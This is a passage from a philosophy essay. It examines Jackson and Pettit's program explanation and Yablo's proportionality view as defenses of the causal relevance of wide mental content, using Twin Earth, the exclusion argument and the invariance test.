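# Program Explanation and Proportionality: Two Defenses of the Causal Relevance of Wide Content

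## Wide content and the two doubts about its causal relevance

Beliefs, desires and intentions have content, meaning that they represent the world as being a certain way, or as the thinker would like it to be. The belief that water is wet is about a particular substance, and its truth depends on what that substance is like. Philosophers call content *wide* (or "broad") when it depends partly on the thinker's environment or history, and *narrow* when the thinker's internal state fixes it completely. Since the 1970s, many have held that most ordinary content is wide. This view raises a problem for everyday explanations of action, which cite what people want and believe and seem to be causal. But muscles respond to nerves, and nerves respond to what happens inside the body, regardless of whether the substance in the thinker's environment is water.

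Two defenses of wide content against this problem have been particularly influential. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit appeal to what they call program explanation, and Stephen Yablo appeals to a requirement that causes be proportional to their effects. All three accept that some content is wide, a view based mostly on one thought experiment.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam introduced the Twin Earth thought experiment in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* begins on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, with a man named Oscar who uses the word "water" competently. Another planet, Twin Earth, matches Earth molecule for molecule and has its own duplicate of Oscar, except that wherever Earth has H2O, Twin Earth has XYZ, a substance with a different microstructure. XYZ falls as rain and fills the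 lakes, and neither man has observed anything that would tell the two liquids apart.

Putnam argued that Twin Oscar's word "water" does not refer to water. Speakers in 1750 used the word for a natural kind, whose members share an underlying nature that explains their observable properties. The underlying nature of what Oscar drank was H2O, though he did not know this. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or discussed H2O. Oscar and Twin Oscar therefore refer to different things despite being alike in every internal respect, and Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

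His argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon saw that it also applies to thoughts. Suppose Oscar is thirsty, sees a glass, believes that it holds water and reaches for it. He wants water, and only H2O would satisfy that desire. At the same moment Twin Oscar reaches for a glass of XYZ. He wants the stuff he calls "water", which philosophers usually call "twater", and has no desire for water. The two desires differ in wide content. If they also have a narrow content, the two men share it, and it is perhaps something like wanting the clear, drinkable liquid from around here. Philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists.

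(The example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies consist mostly of water, so Twin Oscar cannot be an exact duplicate. Putnam's other cases, such as a planet on which aluminum and molybdenum have changed places, avoid the problem, and nothing below depends on the choice.)

The content of a thought depends on the thinker's past surroundings as well as his present ones. If a spaceship carried Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would wake up still wanting water and would mistake XYZ for it. After a long enough stay, his thoughts would probably come to be about XYZ, and he would notice no change. Content also depends on how other people use words. Burge (1979) described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the same man, with the same insides, lived in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments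 in general, his belief would have a different content, one that could be true.

Some philosophers reject these verdicts. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted on natural-kind concepts that refer to nothing, such as the concept of phlogiston, so no real kind could have contributed to their content. He suspects that all the concepts that explain action are narrow. On his view, ordinary content is already narrow, so the problem about action does not arise, though it does for anyone who sides with Putnam and Burge.

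### Supervenience and realizers

One set of properties *supervenes* on another when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. A penny's shape supervenes on its internal makeup, but its being in somebody's pocket does not, since an exact duplicate could be lying in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines content as narrow if a subject's having a state with that content supervenes purely on the subject's intrinsic properties, and as wide otherwise. Oscar and his twin are alike internally, but their desires differ in content, so the content of Oscar's desire does not supervene on his internal state. It supervenes on his internal state together with the relevant parts of his surroundings and past.

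A *realizer* is the particular lower-level state by which a higher-level state is present on some occasion. When a person is in pain, some neural state realizes the pain. A very different state might realize pain in an octopus, so many philosophers call pain *multiply realizable* and do not identify it with any one kind of neural state. Desires for water are also multiply realizable, but they differ from pain in how they depend on their realizers. Suppose a neural state N realizes Oscar's desire for water. Twin Oscar is also in N but does not desire water, so N realizes that desire only given Oscar's surroundings and history. An internal duplicate of someone in pain, by contrast, would on the usual view also be in pain.

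### The threat from within

Everyone in this debate agrees that something in Oscar's head makes his arm move, but they disagree about which of its properties are causally relevant. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The note's pitch and loudness break the glass, and its meaning, if it has one, plays no part. The question is whether the content of a desire is also irrelevant to the movement the desire causes.

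Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, divides the reasons for doubt into two threats. The *threat from within* comes from Twin Earth. Yablo desires water and extends his hand. His twin desires twater and extends his hand in the same way, as would anyone with the same internal makeup in the same circumstances. The movement doesn't seem to require that the desire be *for water*. It seems to need only some internal stand-in, which Yablo calls an intrinsic surrogate, perhaps a brain state or a state with narrow content.

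He puts the point in terms of *screening off*, a notion that recurs throughout the debate. One candidate cause screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. The surrogate screens off the wide desire because, if the man had lived on Twin Earth, he would have had the surrogate without the desire for water and would still have reached out his hand.

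Dretske illustrates the worry with a vending machine. A quarter is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, and a good counterfeit shares all its intrinsic features. The machine responds only to those features, so a coin's being a quarter plays no causal role in the machine's accepting it. The machine's designers rely on the fact that objects of that size and makeup are nearly always quarters. Perhaps brains likewise respond only to the intrinsic features of their internal states, not to their wide content.

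Much in the comparison still favors defenders of content. Coins with the right makeup are almost always quarters, and people in state N in Oscar's environment almost always want water. So it may well be true that if Oscar had not wanted water, he would not have reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003, revised 2023) gives this as one line of reply, on which the surrogate may secure content's connection with behavior rather than displace it. But the conditional might be true because the surrogate alone causes the behavior and content accompanies the surrogate. Its truth is therefore some evidence that content is causally relevant, but does not settle the matter.

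The best-known form of the threat is the causal-powers argument that Jerry Fodor gave in *Psychosemantics* (1987). It has three premises. Mental states causally explain behavior by virtue of their content. A thing's causal powers, its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so twins share them. Wide content is not intrinsic, and twins need not share it. Fodor concluded that the content that explains behavior must be narrow. He gave two reasons for thinking that causal powers are intrinsic. First, causation is local, so the environment can affect what someone does only by first affecting what is inside them. Second, a fair comparison of powers holds the surroundings constant. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar gets water from the tap but has no power that his twin lacks, since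 either man would get the same liquid from the same tap. Fodor wrote that "if mind/brain supervenience goes, the intelligibility of mental causation goes with it," a claim that Frances Egan quotes and disputes in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991).

Critics attacked the second premise. Burge replied that scientists can classify states by their relations to other things even if causation is entirely local. Biologists distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap the two, because they identify an organ's powers relative to its normal environment. Baker (1994) reports in *Content and Context* that Fodor himself came to hold that sciences routinely classify things by relational properties, such as being a planet, and that comparison across contexts does not by itself rule out wide content, since Oscar's request is a request for water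 wherever he makes it. In 1991 Fodor moved to a different argument, about conceptual connections between causes and effects, and he later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

Burge's reply damages the argument as Fodor stated it, but it is less effective against the simpler thought behind it. That thought requires no theory of causal powers, only the observation that both twins reach out an arm.

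One might deny that the twins behave alike. Oscar reaches for water and Twin Oscar reaches for twater, and the difference in their desires accounts for the difference in what they do. A movement counts as an attempt to get water because a desire and a belief about water lie behind it. Yablo does not dispute this. But in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, a talk that covers much of the same ground, he declines to rest his case on it, because both twins also reach out, and in that respect they behave exactly alike. He wants to show that the threat fails even for this shared behavior. This standard is harder to meet and more interesting, since a skeptic can grant that content explains behavior described in terms of content and still ask whether it explains the arm's movement.

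### The threat from below

Yablo introduces the other threat with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, in which a boy, Douglas Spaulding, gives orders at dawn. Clocks chime, birds leap from the trees, and the sun comes up when he points at it. Readers who took this for a report of actual events would think the boy deluded, because the cogwheel and the clapper already guarantee that the courthouse clock will boom, and his command adds nothing. This judgment relies on what Yablo calls the *exclusion principle*, on which X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X causally guarantee it.

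The principle also applies to Douglas's own finger. Its motion is a physical event, and physical antecedents, including events in his brain, guarantee it. His decision to point is distinct from those antecedents, so by the principle it is irrelevant to the motion, and he is as deluded about his finger as he is about the sun. Yablo calls this the *threat from below* because neural states, which are at a lower level of description, displace beliefs and desires.

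The argument rests on two assumptions that need support. The first is that the physical antecedents are sufficient. Most parties to the debate accept some version of the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, because physicists have never yet needed to appeal to anything mental to fill a gap. The second is that the decision is distinct from the neural state. Multiple realizability supports this, since if the same decision could have come about through different neural states, it is hard to identify it with any one of them. Jaegwon Kim developed the fullest and most widely discussed version of the argument.

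The threat from below does not depend on Twin Earth. It applies to pains, and it seems to apply to every multiply realizable property, including those that biologists and geologists cite. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Others, including Kim, think it only makes it more urgent to explain how such properties can be causally relevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* accordingly treats the two threats as separate problems, the problem of externalism and the problem of exclusion.

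The two doubts are also separate in practice, because an answer to one may leave the other unanswered. Appealing to narrow rather than wide content answers the threat from within, since twins share narrow content. But two people with different neurons can presumably share it too, and then each has a neural realizer that threatens to exclude it. Conversely, the claim that a mental state inherits the causal powers of its realizer may be a good reply to the threat from below. But it does little to show that the desire for water as such is causally relevant, since Twin Oscar has the same realizer, with the same powers, and a different desire.

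### Efficacy and relevance

So far "matters" and "does work" have covered two ideas that the defenses distinguish. A property is *causally efficacious* with respect to an effect if it helps to produce the effect because it is that very property. When a square paperweight is pressed into clay, its shape is efficacious in producing a square impression, but its color is not. A property is *causally relevant* if it figures properly in a causal explanation of the effect, whether or not it is efficacious. Every efficacious property is relevant, and the open question is whether a property can be relevant without being efficacious. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but Jackson and Pettit (1988, 1990) relied heavily on the distinction.

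Separating efficacy from relevance changes how the two threats look. Both twins' arms go out, which is quite strong evidence that the environmental part of content is not efficacious in moving them. It is much weaker evidence that content is irrelevant, unless explanations may cite only what produces the effect. Under the exclusion principle as Yablo states it, the excluded factor is *irrelevant*, not merely inefficacious. Anyone who wants relevance without efficacy therefore has to reject the principle in that form. They also have to answer the complaint that this weaker kind of relevance is just epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have causes but no effects.

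Jackson and Pettit grant that the efficacious properties lie at a lower level, but they argue that wide content is causally relevant because its presence ensures, or makes probable, that some efficacious property is there to produce the movement. Yablo argues for the stronger claim that a wide state can itself be the cause of what a thinker does, when it is more proportional to the effect than the competing neural or narrow states.

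## How program explanation works

Jackson and Pettit first used program explanation in 1988 to defend wide content. In "Program Explanation" (1990), they present it more generally, as the solution to a puzzle that arises in physical cases, such as a cracked flask, as well as psychological ones, such as a thirsty man.

### Four assumptions

The puzzle comes from four assumptions, each of which looks plausible by itself:

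1. Anyone who explains an effect causally must cite a property that is causally relevant to it.
2. One way for a property to be causally relevant is to be causally efficacious.
3. A property F is *not* efficacious in producing an effect if three conditions hold together: (a) there is a distinct property G such that F is efficacious only if G is; (b) F's presence does not help to produce G's presence in the way that G, if efficacious, helps to produce the effect; and (c) F does not combine with G as a further contributor to the effect.
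4. Efficacy is the only way for a property to be causally relevant.

The conditions under (3) do not rule out ordinary causes. In a row of three dominoes, the fall of the first topples the last only if the fall of the second does. But the first domino's fall helps to produce the second's, so (b) fails and the first domino's fall still counts as efficacious. When two people push a stalled car that neither could move alone, each push is efficacious only if the other is, but the pushes combine, so (c) fails. All three conditions hold only when F depends on G for any influence it has, and F neither helps to produce G nor combines with G to produce the effect.

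Suppose a closed glass flask cracks because the water inside is boiling. Some molecules struck the glass hard enough to break the bonds at one spot. The water's temperature could have been efficacious only if their momentum was too. But the temperature is a kind of average over the motion of all the molecules, including these, so it did not speed them up beforehand, and it did not strike the glass alongside them. So the temperature was not efficacious.

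The same is true of a lump of uranium, which emits radiation over some period because some of its atoms are decaying. Particular atoms produce the radiation. It is also true that *some atoms or other* are decaying, but this fact does not make those atoms decay or add any radiation.

The square peg example comes from Putnam. In the version in Demeter's *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (2002), a rigid one-inch cube goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. The peg's diagonal is about 1.41 inches, so with the peg centered over the round hole, each corner extends about a fifth of an inch past the rim. On any given attempt, particular patches of the peg meet particular patches of the board. Their resistance stops the peg, and the squareness exerts no additional force.

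This reasoning seems to apply to most of the properties that causal explanations cite. Jackson and Pettit's examples, some of which Beebee quotes in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* (2017), include a group's being cohesive, a mental state's being the belief that p, and a biological trait's maximizing inclusive fitness. None of these properties is efficacious by the three conditions. If efficacy is the only kind of relevance, then citing them does not explain anything causally. Only explanations in terms of basic physics would count as causal, which would exclude those given by almost everyone who offers causal explanations, including economists, physicians and most chemists.

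Jackson and Pettit conclude that one of the assumptions must be false, and they reject the claim that a property must be efficacious to be causally relevant. The alternatives are worse, because anyone who holds that temperature is efficacious has to say what it contributes beyond what the molecules contribute, and it is difficult to make sense of a causal explanation that cites nothing causally relevant.

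### Program and process explanations

If temperature is relevant without being efficacious, it must be relevant in some other way. Jackson and Pettit propose that a property can be relevant by *programming for* an effect. A higher-level property does this when it ensures, or makes probable, that an efficacious property is present, and the efficacious property produces the effect. When some of the uranium's atoms are decaying, the decay of some particular atom is bound to emit radiation. When the water is boiling, some molecules are overwhelmingly likely to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit compare this to a computer program, which guarantees that certain things will happen in a machine although electrical processes alone produce them.

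A program explanation cites the programming property, while a process explanation cites the properties that produced the effect. In the strict sense, process explanations would presumably have to be given in terms of fundamental physics. According to Demeter, Jackson and Pettit also allow a relative sense, in which neurological properties are efficacious relative to mental ones, and biochemical properties relative to neurological ones. This lets a physiologist give a process explanation without knowing any particle physics or assuming that there is a lowest level.

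Program explanations are useful even when the details of a process are known. Someone who knew the path of every molecule in the flask would know exactly how the glass cracked. But they would not know from that alone that it would have cracked even if those molecules had missed, because others would soon have struck it. The process explanation describes what actually happened, and the program explanation adds that many other histories would have had the same outcome.

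Beebee quotes an example from the 1988 paper that illustrates the difference. A conductor is annoyed because someone coughed. Fred was the one who coughed, but a cough from Mary or Harry would have annoyed the conductor just as much. Someone told only that Fred's cough annoyed the conductor might wonder whether the conductor had something against Fred.

An observer with unlimited knowledge could presumably work out all the alternatives, and so might not need program explanations. Alexander Miller made this argument about moral properties, after considering whether moral realists could use program explanation to show that wrongness explains things. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007) replies that his argument is inadequate. A more general reply is that an observer who works out what would have happened if other molecules had struck the glass has gone beyond the process explanation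 and recovered what the program explanation conveys, even if he never uses the word "temperature".

Jackson and Pettit do not claim that every program explanation adds something in this way. We can explain why a glass broke when knocked by saying that it was fragile, because its fragility ensures that it has some molecular structure that makes it break when knocked. But once we know that the knock broke the glass because of its structure, we already know that the glass had a property of that sort, so it doesn't help to add that it was fragile. With boiling water, we do learn something more about which other motions would have had the same effect. Pettit later wrote, in a passage that Beebee quotes, that he and Jackson had discussed dispositions like fragility only to show that programming "need not add to our causal understanding".

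### Invariance under variation of realizers

The account so far does not specify which higher-level properties program for an effect, and an event has many properties that accompany the one that produces the effect. In "Causation in the Philosophy of Mind" (1990), Jackson and Pettit offer a test. A higher-level property is causally relevant if the effect would still have occurred had that property been realized differently.

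Suppose a man dies after drinking coffee with arsenic in it. He swallowed a particular dose, and particular molecules interfered with particular enzymes in his cells. He would still have died if he had swallowed different arsenic molecules or a somewhat different dose, so the arsenic is relevant to his death. Drinking that cupful was also drinking coffee. But if we keep the coffee and vary what else is in it, he survives in nearly all cases, so the coffee is not relevant.

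The aluminium ladder example shows that two properties can share a realizer without both explaining the same effect. A woman dies when her aluminium ladder touches a power line. The ladder conducts electricity because of the free electrons in the metal, which are also largely responsible for its opacity and its ability to conduct heat. Yet its electrical conductivity explains her death, and its opacity does not. She would still have died if the ladder had been copper, which also conducts electricity, but she would probably have lived if it had been dry wood, even though it would still have been opaque.

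Showing that a mental property's realizer is a cause is not enough to show that the property is causally relevant, though some philosophers hope it is. The free electrons are a cause of the woman's death and realize both conductivity and opacity, but the opacity is irrelevant to her death.

The relevant property can depend on several things at once. Suppose an elevator's motor cuts out when the load exceeds 1,000 kilograms, and the elevator doesn't move when thirteen adults averaging 80 kilograms get in. The sensor responds to forces from particular people standing in particular places, but the elevator would not have moved with any other passengers whose combined weight was over the limit. So the excess load is relevant. The number of passengers isn't, even if the sign on the wall mentions it, because thirteen children would have gone up.

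Jackson and Pettit also use a weighing machine with two platforms to show that a property can supervene on a relevant property without being relevant itself. Suppose the machine has one pointer, which registers the combined load. With 6 kilograms on the left platform and 4 on the right, the total is 10, the difference is 2, and the pointer moves to 10. If we keep the total and change the weights to 7 and 3, the pointer still moves to 10. If we keep the difference and change the weights to 9 and 7, it moves to 16. So the total is relevant to the reading and the difference is not, although both supervene on the same efficacious weights.

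### Epiphenomenalism under another name

The most common complaint about program explanation is that Jackson and Pettit concede epiphenomenalism when they admit that higher-level properties don't produce anything, and that calling those properties causally relevant changes only the terminology.

Kim made a version of this complaint in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He thought program explanation was substantially the same as *supervenient causation*, a model he had once advocated. In Demeter's account of the model, one thing's being F is a supervenient cause of another's being F* if an underlying property G fixes F, an underlying property G* fixes F*, and G and G* are causally connected. Kim regarded this as a kind of epiphenomenal causation, since all the causing happens at the level of G and G*. Citing F might convey information about what happens at that level, but he denied that this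 amounts to a causal explanation, writing that any weaker standard "would merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation".

Demeter argues that program explanation differs from Kim's model. On Kim's model, a thing's higher-level properties depend only on its own parts, which leaves no room for wide content, while Jackson and Pettit designed program explanation to accommodate it. Demeter also argues that Kim's model, unlike program explanation, requires a lowest physical level.

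These are real differences, but Kim's definition would apply equally well if we let F depend on a thing's surroundings as well as its parts. The weighing machine gives a better argument. The two weights fix the difference between them and cause the reading, so the difference is a supervenient cause of the reading by Kim's definition, but it is irrelevant by Jackson and Pettit's test. Their account is therefore more demanding, which fits Jackson's later view, reported by Demeter, that program explanation is a special version of supervenient causation.

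However, a critic can grant that the total weight is relevant in some way that the difference is not, and still insist that neither causes anything. Ned Block made a similar point in "Can the Mind Change the World?" (1990). Suppose a bullfighter's red cape angers a bull. The cape is also provocative, meaning that it has some property or other that angers bulls. Only its redness seems to cause the anger. If its provocativeness were also sufficient for the anger, the anger would have two sufficient causes, which seems too many. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* describes this as effectively the same strategy as Kim's.

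Jackson and Pettit reply that arsenic and inflation are in the same position as content. Having swallowed arsenic is not efficacious by their three conditions, since particular molecules did the damage. Inflation causes people to ask for raises only through the particular prices they pay. If lacking efficacy makes a property epiphenomenal, then having swallowed arsenic is epiphenomenal with respect to poisoning. Hardly anyone would accept that, and those who do can't object that content is worse off than arsenic or inflation.

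This reply works against a critic who thinks the mind poses a special problem. It works less well against one who thinks arsenic has a better claim to efficacy than content does. Chemists can say what arsenic is in physical terms, so perhaps being arsenic should count as efficacious after all. But inflation can't be defended this way, because it could consist of rising prices for bread, rent or almost anything else. A critic who dismisses content on these grounds probably has to dismiss most of economics too.

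Beebee accepts that Jackson and Pettit's examples are genuine explanations, but thinks they were wrong in 1990 to call the properties involved causally *relevant*, because this ascribes to the properties "a distinctively causal, and not merely explanatory, role". She points out that Jackson and Pettit themselves describe such a property as "perfectly inert", and that Jackson wrote in 2012 that "functional properties do not do any causing".

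Beebee's main argument is about double-counting. Her example is the pillowcases blowing about on her washing line, which have the disposition to move in exactly that way when hung exactly as they are in exactly that wind. We could come up with a disposition like this for nearly any cause and effect, and if all of them are causally relevant, then every effect has far more causes than anyone thought. Functionalists say that to be in pain is to be in some state that typically has certain causes, such as injury, and certain effects, such as saying "ouch". Beebee argues that pain, defined this way, is too much like the pillowcases' disposition for us to count one as relevant and not the other.

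Pettit responds that functional states differ from dispositions. A disposition is defined by a single connection with its manifestation, so it is not distinct enough from the manifestation to cause it. A functional state has to meet several conditions, which usually describe what typically happens rather than what always happens. So when we cite the state to explain one of its effects, we learn that the effect is connected to the other conditions. For instance, if someone says "ouch" because she is in pain, we learn that she is in a state of the sort that injuries cause.

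Beebee replies that distinctness isn't enough. Sending the speaker an invitation was a potential cause of a seminar. The connection between its being a potential cause and the seminar's taking place is contingent, since the speaker's train might have been canceled. But surely being a potential cause of the seminar isn't itself causally relevant to it.

The invariance test gives the right answer here. If we keep the property of being a potential cause of a seminar but vary the event that has it, there is often no seminar, since many potential causes, such as a colleague's casual suggestion, would not have led to one. The test also gives the right answer in another of Beebee's examples, in which a cat stands on a keyboard and so is a "letter-maker", something in a state that typically makes letters appear on her screen. Being a letter-maker fails the test for the appearance of a "k", since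 a cat on a different key would have produced a different letter.

But the cat's being a letter-maker passes the test for the appearance of *some letter or other*, and here Beebee's objection has more force. Jackson and Pettit can say that this explanation is like explaining breakage by fragility, and adds nothing once we know about the paw. But if they say the same about pain and saying "ouch", they give up a standard example of mental causation. Their position is stronger for effects that don't help define the state, as when pain leads someone to cancel a dinner.

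Others have tried to restore causal efficacy to mental properties. Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond program explanation*, look for an account that gives these properties more than a programming role. As Moore and Campbell (2015) summarize their position in *On the Metaphysics of Mental Causation*, mental events are causally efficacious because they are physical events. This seems right, but the question was about properties, not events. When Dretske's soprano shatters the glass, her singing is efficacious, but the meaning of what she sings is irrelevant. The Macdonalds saw that more was needed. In an earlier chapter, *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, they observe that "causal relevance" in recent literature seems to be short for "causal-explanatory relevance", so the worry is whether mental properties are explanatorily redundant. On that understanding, Jackson and Pettit's reply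 to the stopgap objection is also a reply to the charge of epiphenomenalism.

Beebee thinks that we could live with epiphenomenalism of this kind. Citing someone's pain would still be informative, because it would rule out other explanations of the "ouch", for example that she was acting in a play or wanted sympathy. Her being in pain would still be an event that causes things, though not because it is a pain. And we could still influence people by way of their mental states. If Sally is dawdling because she believes that her train leaves in half an hour, when it actually leaves in twenty minutes, I can get her to hurry by showing her the timetable, without knowing anything about her brain. If Beebee is right, her disagreement with Jackson and Pettit makes little difference to how we should explain and predict behavior, though it does make a difference to whether we should say that Sally's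 belief, as such, is a cause of her dawdling.

### Is "program" more than a metaphor?

Computer programs consist of instructions that someone writes, but nobody wrote instructions for the uranium or the flask. If "program" were only a suggestive comparison, the account would not explain what it is for a property to be relevant without being efficacious.

Jackson and Pettit can do without the word "program". They can say that a property F is relevant to an effect if F's presence ensures or makes probable the presence of some efficacious property, and if the effect would have occurred even if F had had a different realizer. But "ensures or makes probable" covers several relations. If some atoms are decaying, it follows logically that particular atoms are. The peg's squareness ensures, by geometry, that it overlaps the rim. The water's boiling makes a hard enough collision statistically likely.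 Perhaps this variety is harmless, since what matters is that the effect doesn't depend on which realizer F has.

Demeter proposes that we understand causal relevance in terms of chances. On this view, a cause C need only raise the chance of an effect E:

ch<sub>C</sub>(E) > ch<sub>∼C</sub>(E)

In words, E is more likely with C than without it. Programming properties often raise the chances of effects. For example, a flask is much more likely to crack if the water in it is boiling. Demeter adds that a mental state and a neurological state may give the same behavior different chances, because the mental state depends on more than the neurological one. He concludes that they are different causes and that neither takes away the other's causal power.

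Raising the probability of an effect is probably not enough for relevance. A falling barometer raises the chance of a storm without being relevant to it, so we need to know what to hold fixed when we compare the chances. If we hold fixed all the facts about how the molecules are moving, the water's temperature doesn't raise the chance of a crack any further, so it comes out irrelevant. If we let those facts vary, we are asking what would happen with other realizers, which is the invariance test again.

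The invariance test has its own difficulties, because its result depends on how widely we vary the realizers. Jackson and Pettit can't require that the effect occur with every possible realizer, since there is some tiny chance that boiling water won't break the glass. But if only the most similar realizers count, the test is too easy to pass. Beebee imagines Jagbir smiling at Jake, who smiles back. Jagbir's smiling makes it true that she is smiling or climbing Everest. In situations much like the actual one, she has this property only by smiling, and Jake always smiles back, so the property passes the test. It fails only if we also consider remote situations in which she is halfway up the mountain. For wide content, we would also have to decide whether to vary the thinker's surroundings.

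The test also lets in properties that are too specific. Suppose the flask contained boiling water and had a blue label. The property of containing boiling water *and having a blue label* makes it very likely that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough to crack it, and the flask would still have cracked if different molecules had done so. This property therefore passes the test as easily as boiling does, although the label had nothing to do with the crack. If we ruled out the label because the flask would have cracked without it, we would also have to rule out the peg's squareness, because a hexagonal peg of the same maximum width would have stuck too.

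## Whether program explanation covers wide content

The flask's blue label is easy to dismiss because nobody would mention it when explaining the crack. People do mention water when they explain what Oscar does, but a skeptic may think that his desire's being *for water* is as irrelevant to his arm's movement as the label is to the crack. Jackson and Pettit give reasons to think otherwise in their first paper on the subject.

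### The 1988 argument

In *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988), Jackson and Pettit ask what wide content implies for functionalism. Functionalists call a mental state's typical causes and effects its causal role. The *occupant* of the role is the internal state that plays it in a particular person. If we describe roles only in terms of stimulation of the body's surface and bodily movements, Oscar and Twin Oscar have states with the same roles, so a functionalist has to say that they have the same desire. Putnam's argument implies that their desires differ.

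Functionalists could respond by theorizing only about narrow content. Jackson and Pettit instead defend what they call the simplest reply, which is to let the roles extend into the environment. On this view, someone who wants water is in an internal state that encounters with water helped to form and that, in ordinary conditions, leads the person to get some. The neural state N occupies this role in Oscar and a similar role involving XYZ in Twin Oscar.

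This makes the threat from within more pressing, because lakes and rivers can't move Oscar's arm except through his nerves. Jackson and Pettit agree that the wide property isn't efficacious. Figdor lists their paper, along with work by Fodor and Kim, as examples of the view that wide content properties are not causal powers, or at least that it is hard to see how they could be.

They argue that the wide desire is causally relevant because it programs for the movement. Suppose Oscar wants water and believes that the glass in front of him contains some. Since he wants water, he must be in some internal state that occupies the water role. A state occupies that role only if, together with a belief about where water is, it tends to move the person toward that place. So, given Oscar's belief and his surroundings, his wanting water makes it very likely that he is in a state with neural properties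 that will send his hand toward the glass. Those neural properties then produce the movement.

The desire also passes the invariance test. A chemist who thinks of water as H2O and a child who thinks of it as what comes out of the tap are presumably in quite different internal states. But if both want water and see a glass of it, both will reach for it.

Oscar's present surroundings also matter, because they determine whether reaching gets him any water. If he were moved to Twin Earth overnight, he would reach for a glass of XYZ. Strictly, then, his desire programs for his reaching toward what he takes to be water, and for his reaching toward water only where things are mostly what they seem.

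### Why the twin is not a counterexample

A property can program for an effect without being necessary for it. One elevator can fail to move because it is overloaded even if another fails to move because something is blocking its doors. Similarly, Oscar's desire for water can program for his reaching even though wanting water isn't necessary for reaching. Twin Oscar reaches without wanting water, and his desire for twater programs for his reaching.

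The invariance test doesn't cover the Twin Earth case either, because it keeps the desire for water fixed and varies what realizes it. Twin Oscar doesn't have that desire, so using him as a counterexample changes the property that the test is supposed to hold fixed.

So the twin case doesn't refute the 1988 argument, but it raises a doubt that the elevator example obscures. A blocked door and an excess load stop elevators by different mechanisms, whereas the twins' arms move by the same mechanism, because both men are in N. A closer comparison is two overloaded elevators, one in Paris and one in Rome. Being overloaded and in Paris ensures that the first elevator won't move. The second is no counterexample, since being overloaded and in Rome ensures that it won't move either, yet the city is clearly irrelevant to why each elevator stays still.

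### The idle component

The city, like the blue label, is an idle part of a property that passes the invariance test. If the woman with the aluminium ladder bought it on a Tuesday, its being *a good conductor and bought on a Tuesday* also passes. The test can't distinguish such properties from ones that are relevant as a whole.

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor gives an example of a relational property that is plainly causally idle. He calls every particle in the universe an H-particle when his coin is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the coin changes the kind to which every particle belongs, but physicists can ignore the change. The property of wanting water while made of H-particles ensures that Oscar is in an internal state that will move his hand, and his hand would still have moved if a different internal state had realized the property. If this property passes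 the test, the fact that wanting water also passes doesn't show that the *water* matters.

A defender might say that water, unlike the coin, is connected with Oscar's insides, because he is in N partly as a result of growing up drinking water. But a ladder may conduct electricity partly because of the smelter it came from, and once we know that it conducts, the smelter doesn't help explain the woman's death. So a factor that helped produce the efficacious state may not help explain what that state causes.

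### Preferring the explanation that says less

The natural repair is to prefer the less specific explanation. If having property F entails having property G, and G alone also ensures the effect, we should cite G rather than F. This excludes the Tuesday, the label and the city from the explanation.

It also seems to remove water from the explanation, which is a problem for Jackson and Pettit. Anyone who wants water and believes that the glass contains water wants something that he believes the glass contains. This weaker description is true of both twins. Provided that neither has a stronger reason to keep still, the state it describes ensures reaching about as well as the wide desire and belief do.

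Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, reaches a similar verdict from how we ordinarily predict behavior. If someone secretly swapped the twins' glasses, each would drink the other's liquid, because people respond to how a liquid looks and tastes, not to its hidden structure. Crawford suggests two rough laws that apply to both men. If a person sees a liquid that looks like water, he comes to believe it is called "water". If he is thirsty, wants not to be, and believes a liquid is called "water", he drinks it. Two thirsty people fall under these laws even if their brains are quite different.

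These laws do not support narrow content, however. Believing that something is called "water" relates a thinker to a word, and Crawford argues that such properties are relational even though the twins share them. The repair threatens narrow content too. If Oscar wants the clear, drinkable liquid from around here, the "clear" part of that content makes no difference on an occasion when he would have reached just as readily for a murky liquid. So someone who uses the repair against wide content can't assume narrow content will take its place.

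The repair also has no obvious stopping point. Instead of saying that the peg was square, we could say that it was more than an inch across at its widest, or that it had some shape that wouldn't go through the hole. Each description is less informative than the one before, and the last explains hardly anything. To avoid this, we might allow ourselves to remove only separate, added conditions. We could then delete "bought on a Tuesday" but not replace squareness with something vaguer.

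With this restriction, wide desires are not ruled out, because wanting water isn't an internal condition with an environmental condition added on. Imagine a third planet, where a harmless mineral turns the water brown and the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ. A woman who grew up there wants water, but she thinks of it as the brown liquid, so she is in a different internal state, M. An internal duplicate of Oscar who grew up there would be in N, and he would want XYZ. If wanting water were an internal condition plus an environmental one, N would meet the internal condition, since Oscar wants water on Earth, and the third planet would meet the environmental one, since the woman wants water there. Oscar's duplicate would then want water too. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues in this way that many wide conditions are not conjunctions of a narrow condition and an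 environmental one, and he calls these wide conditions *prime*.

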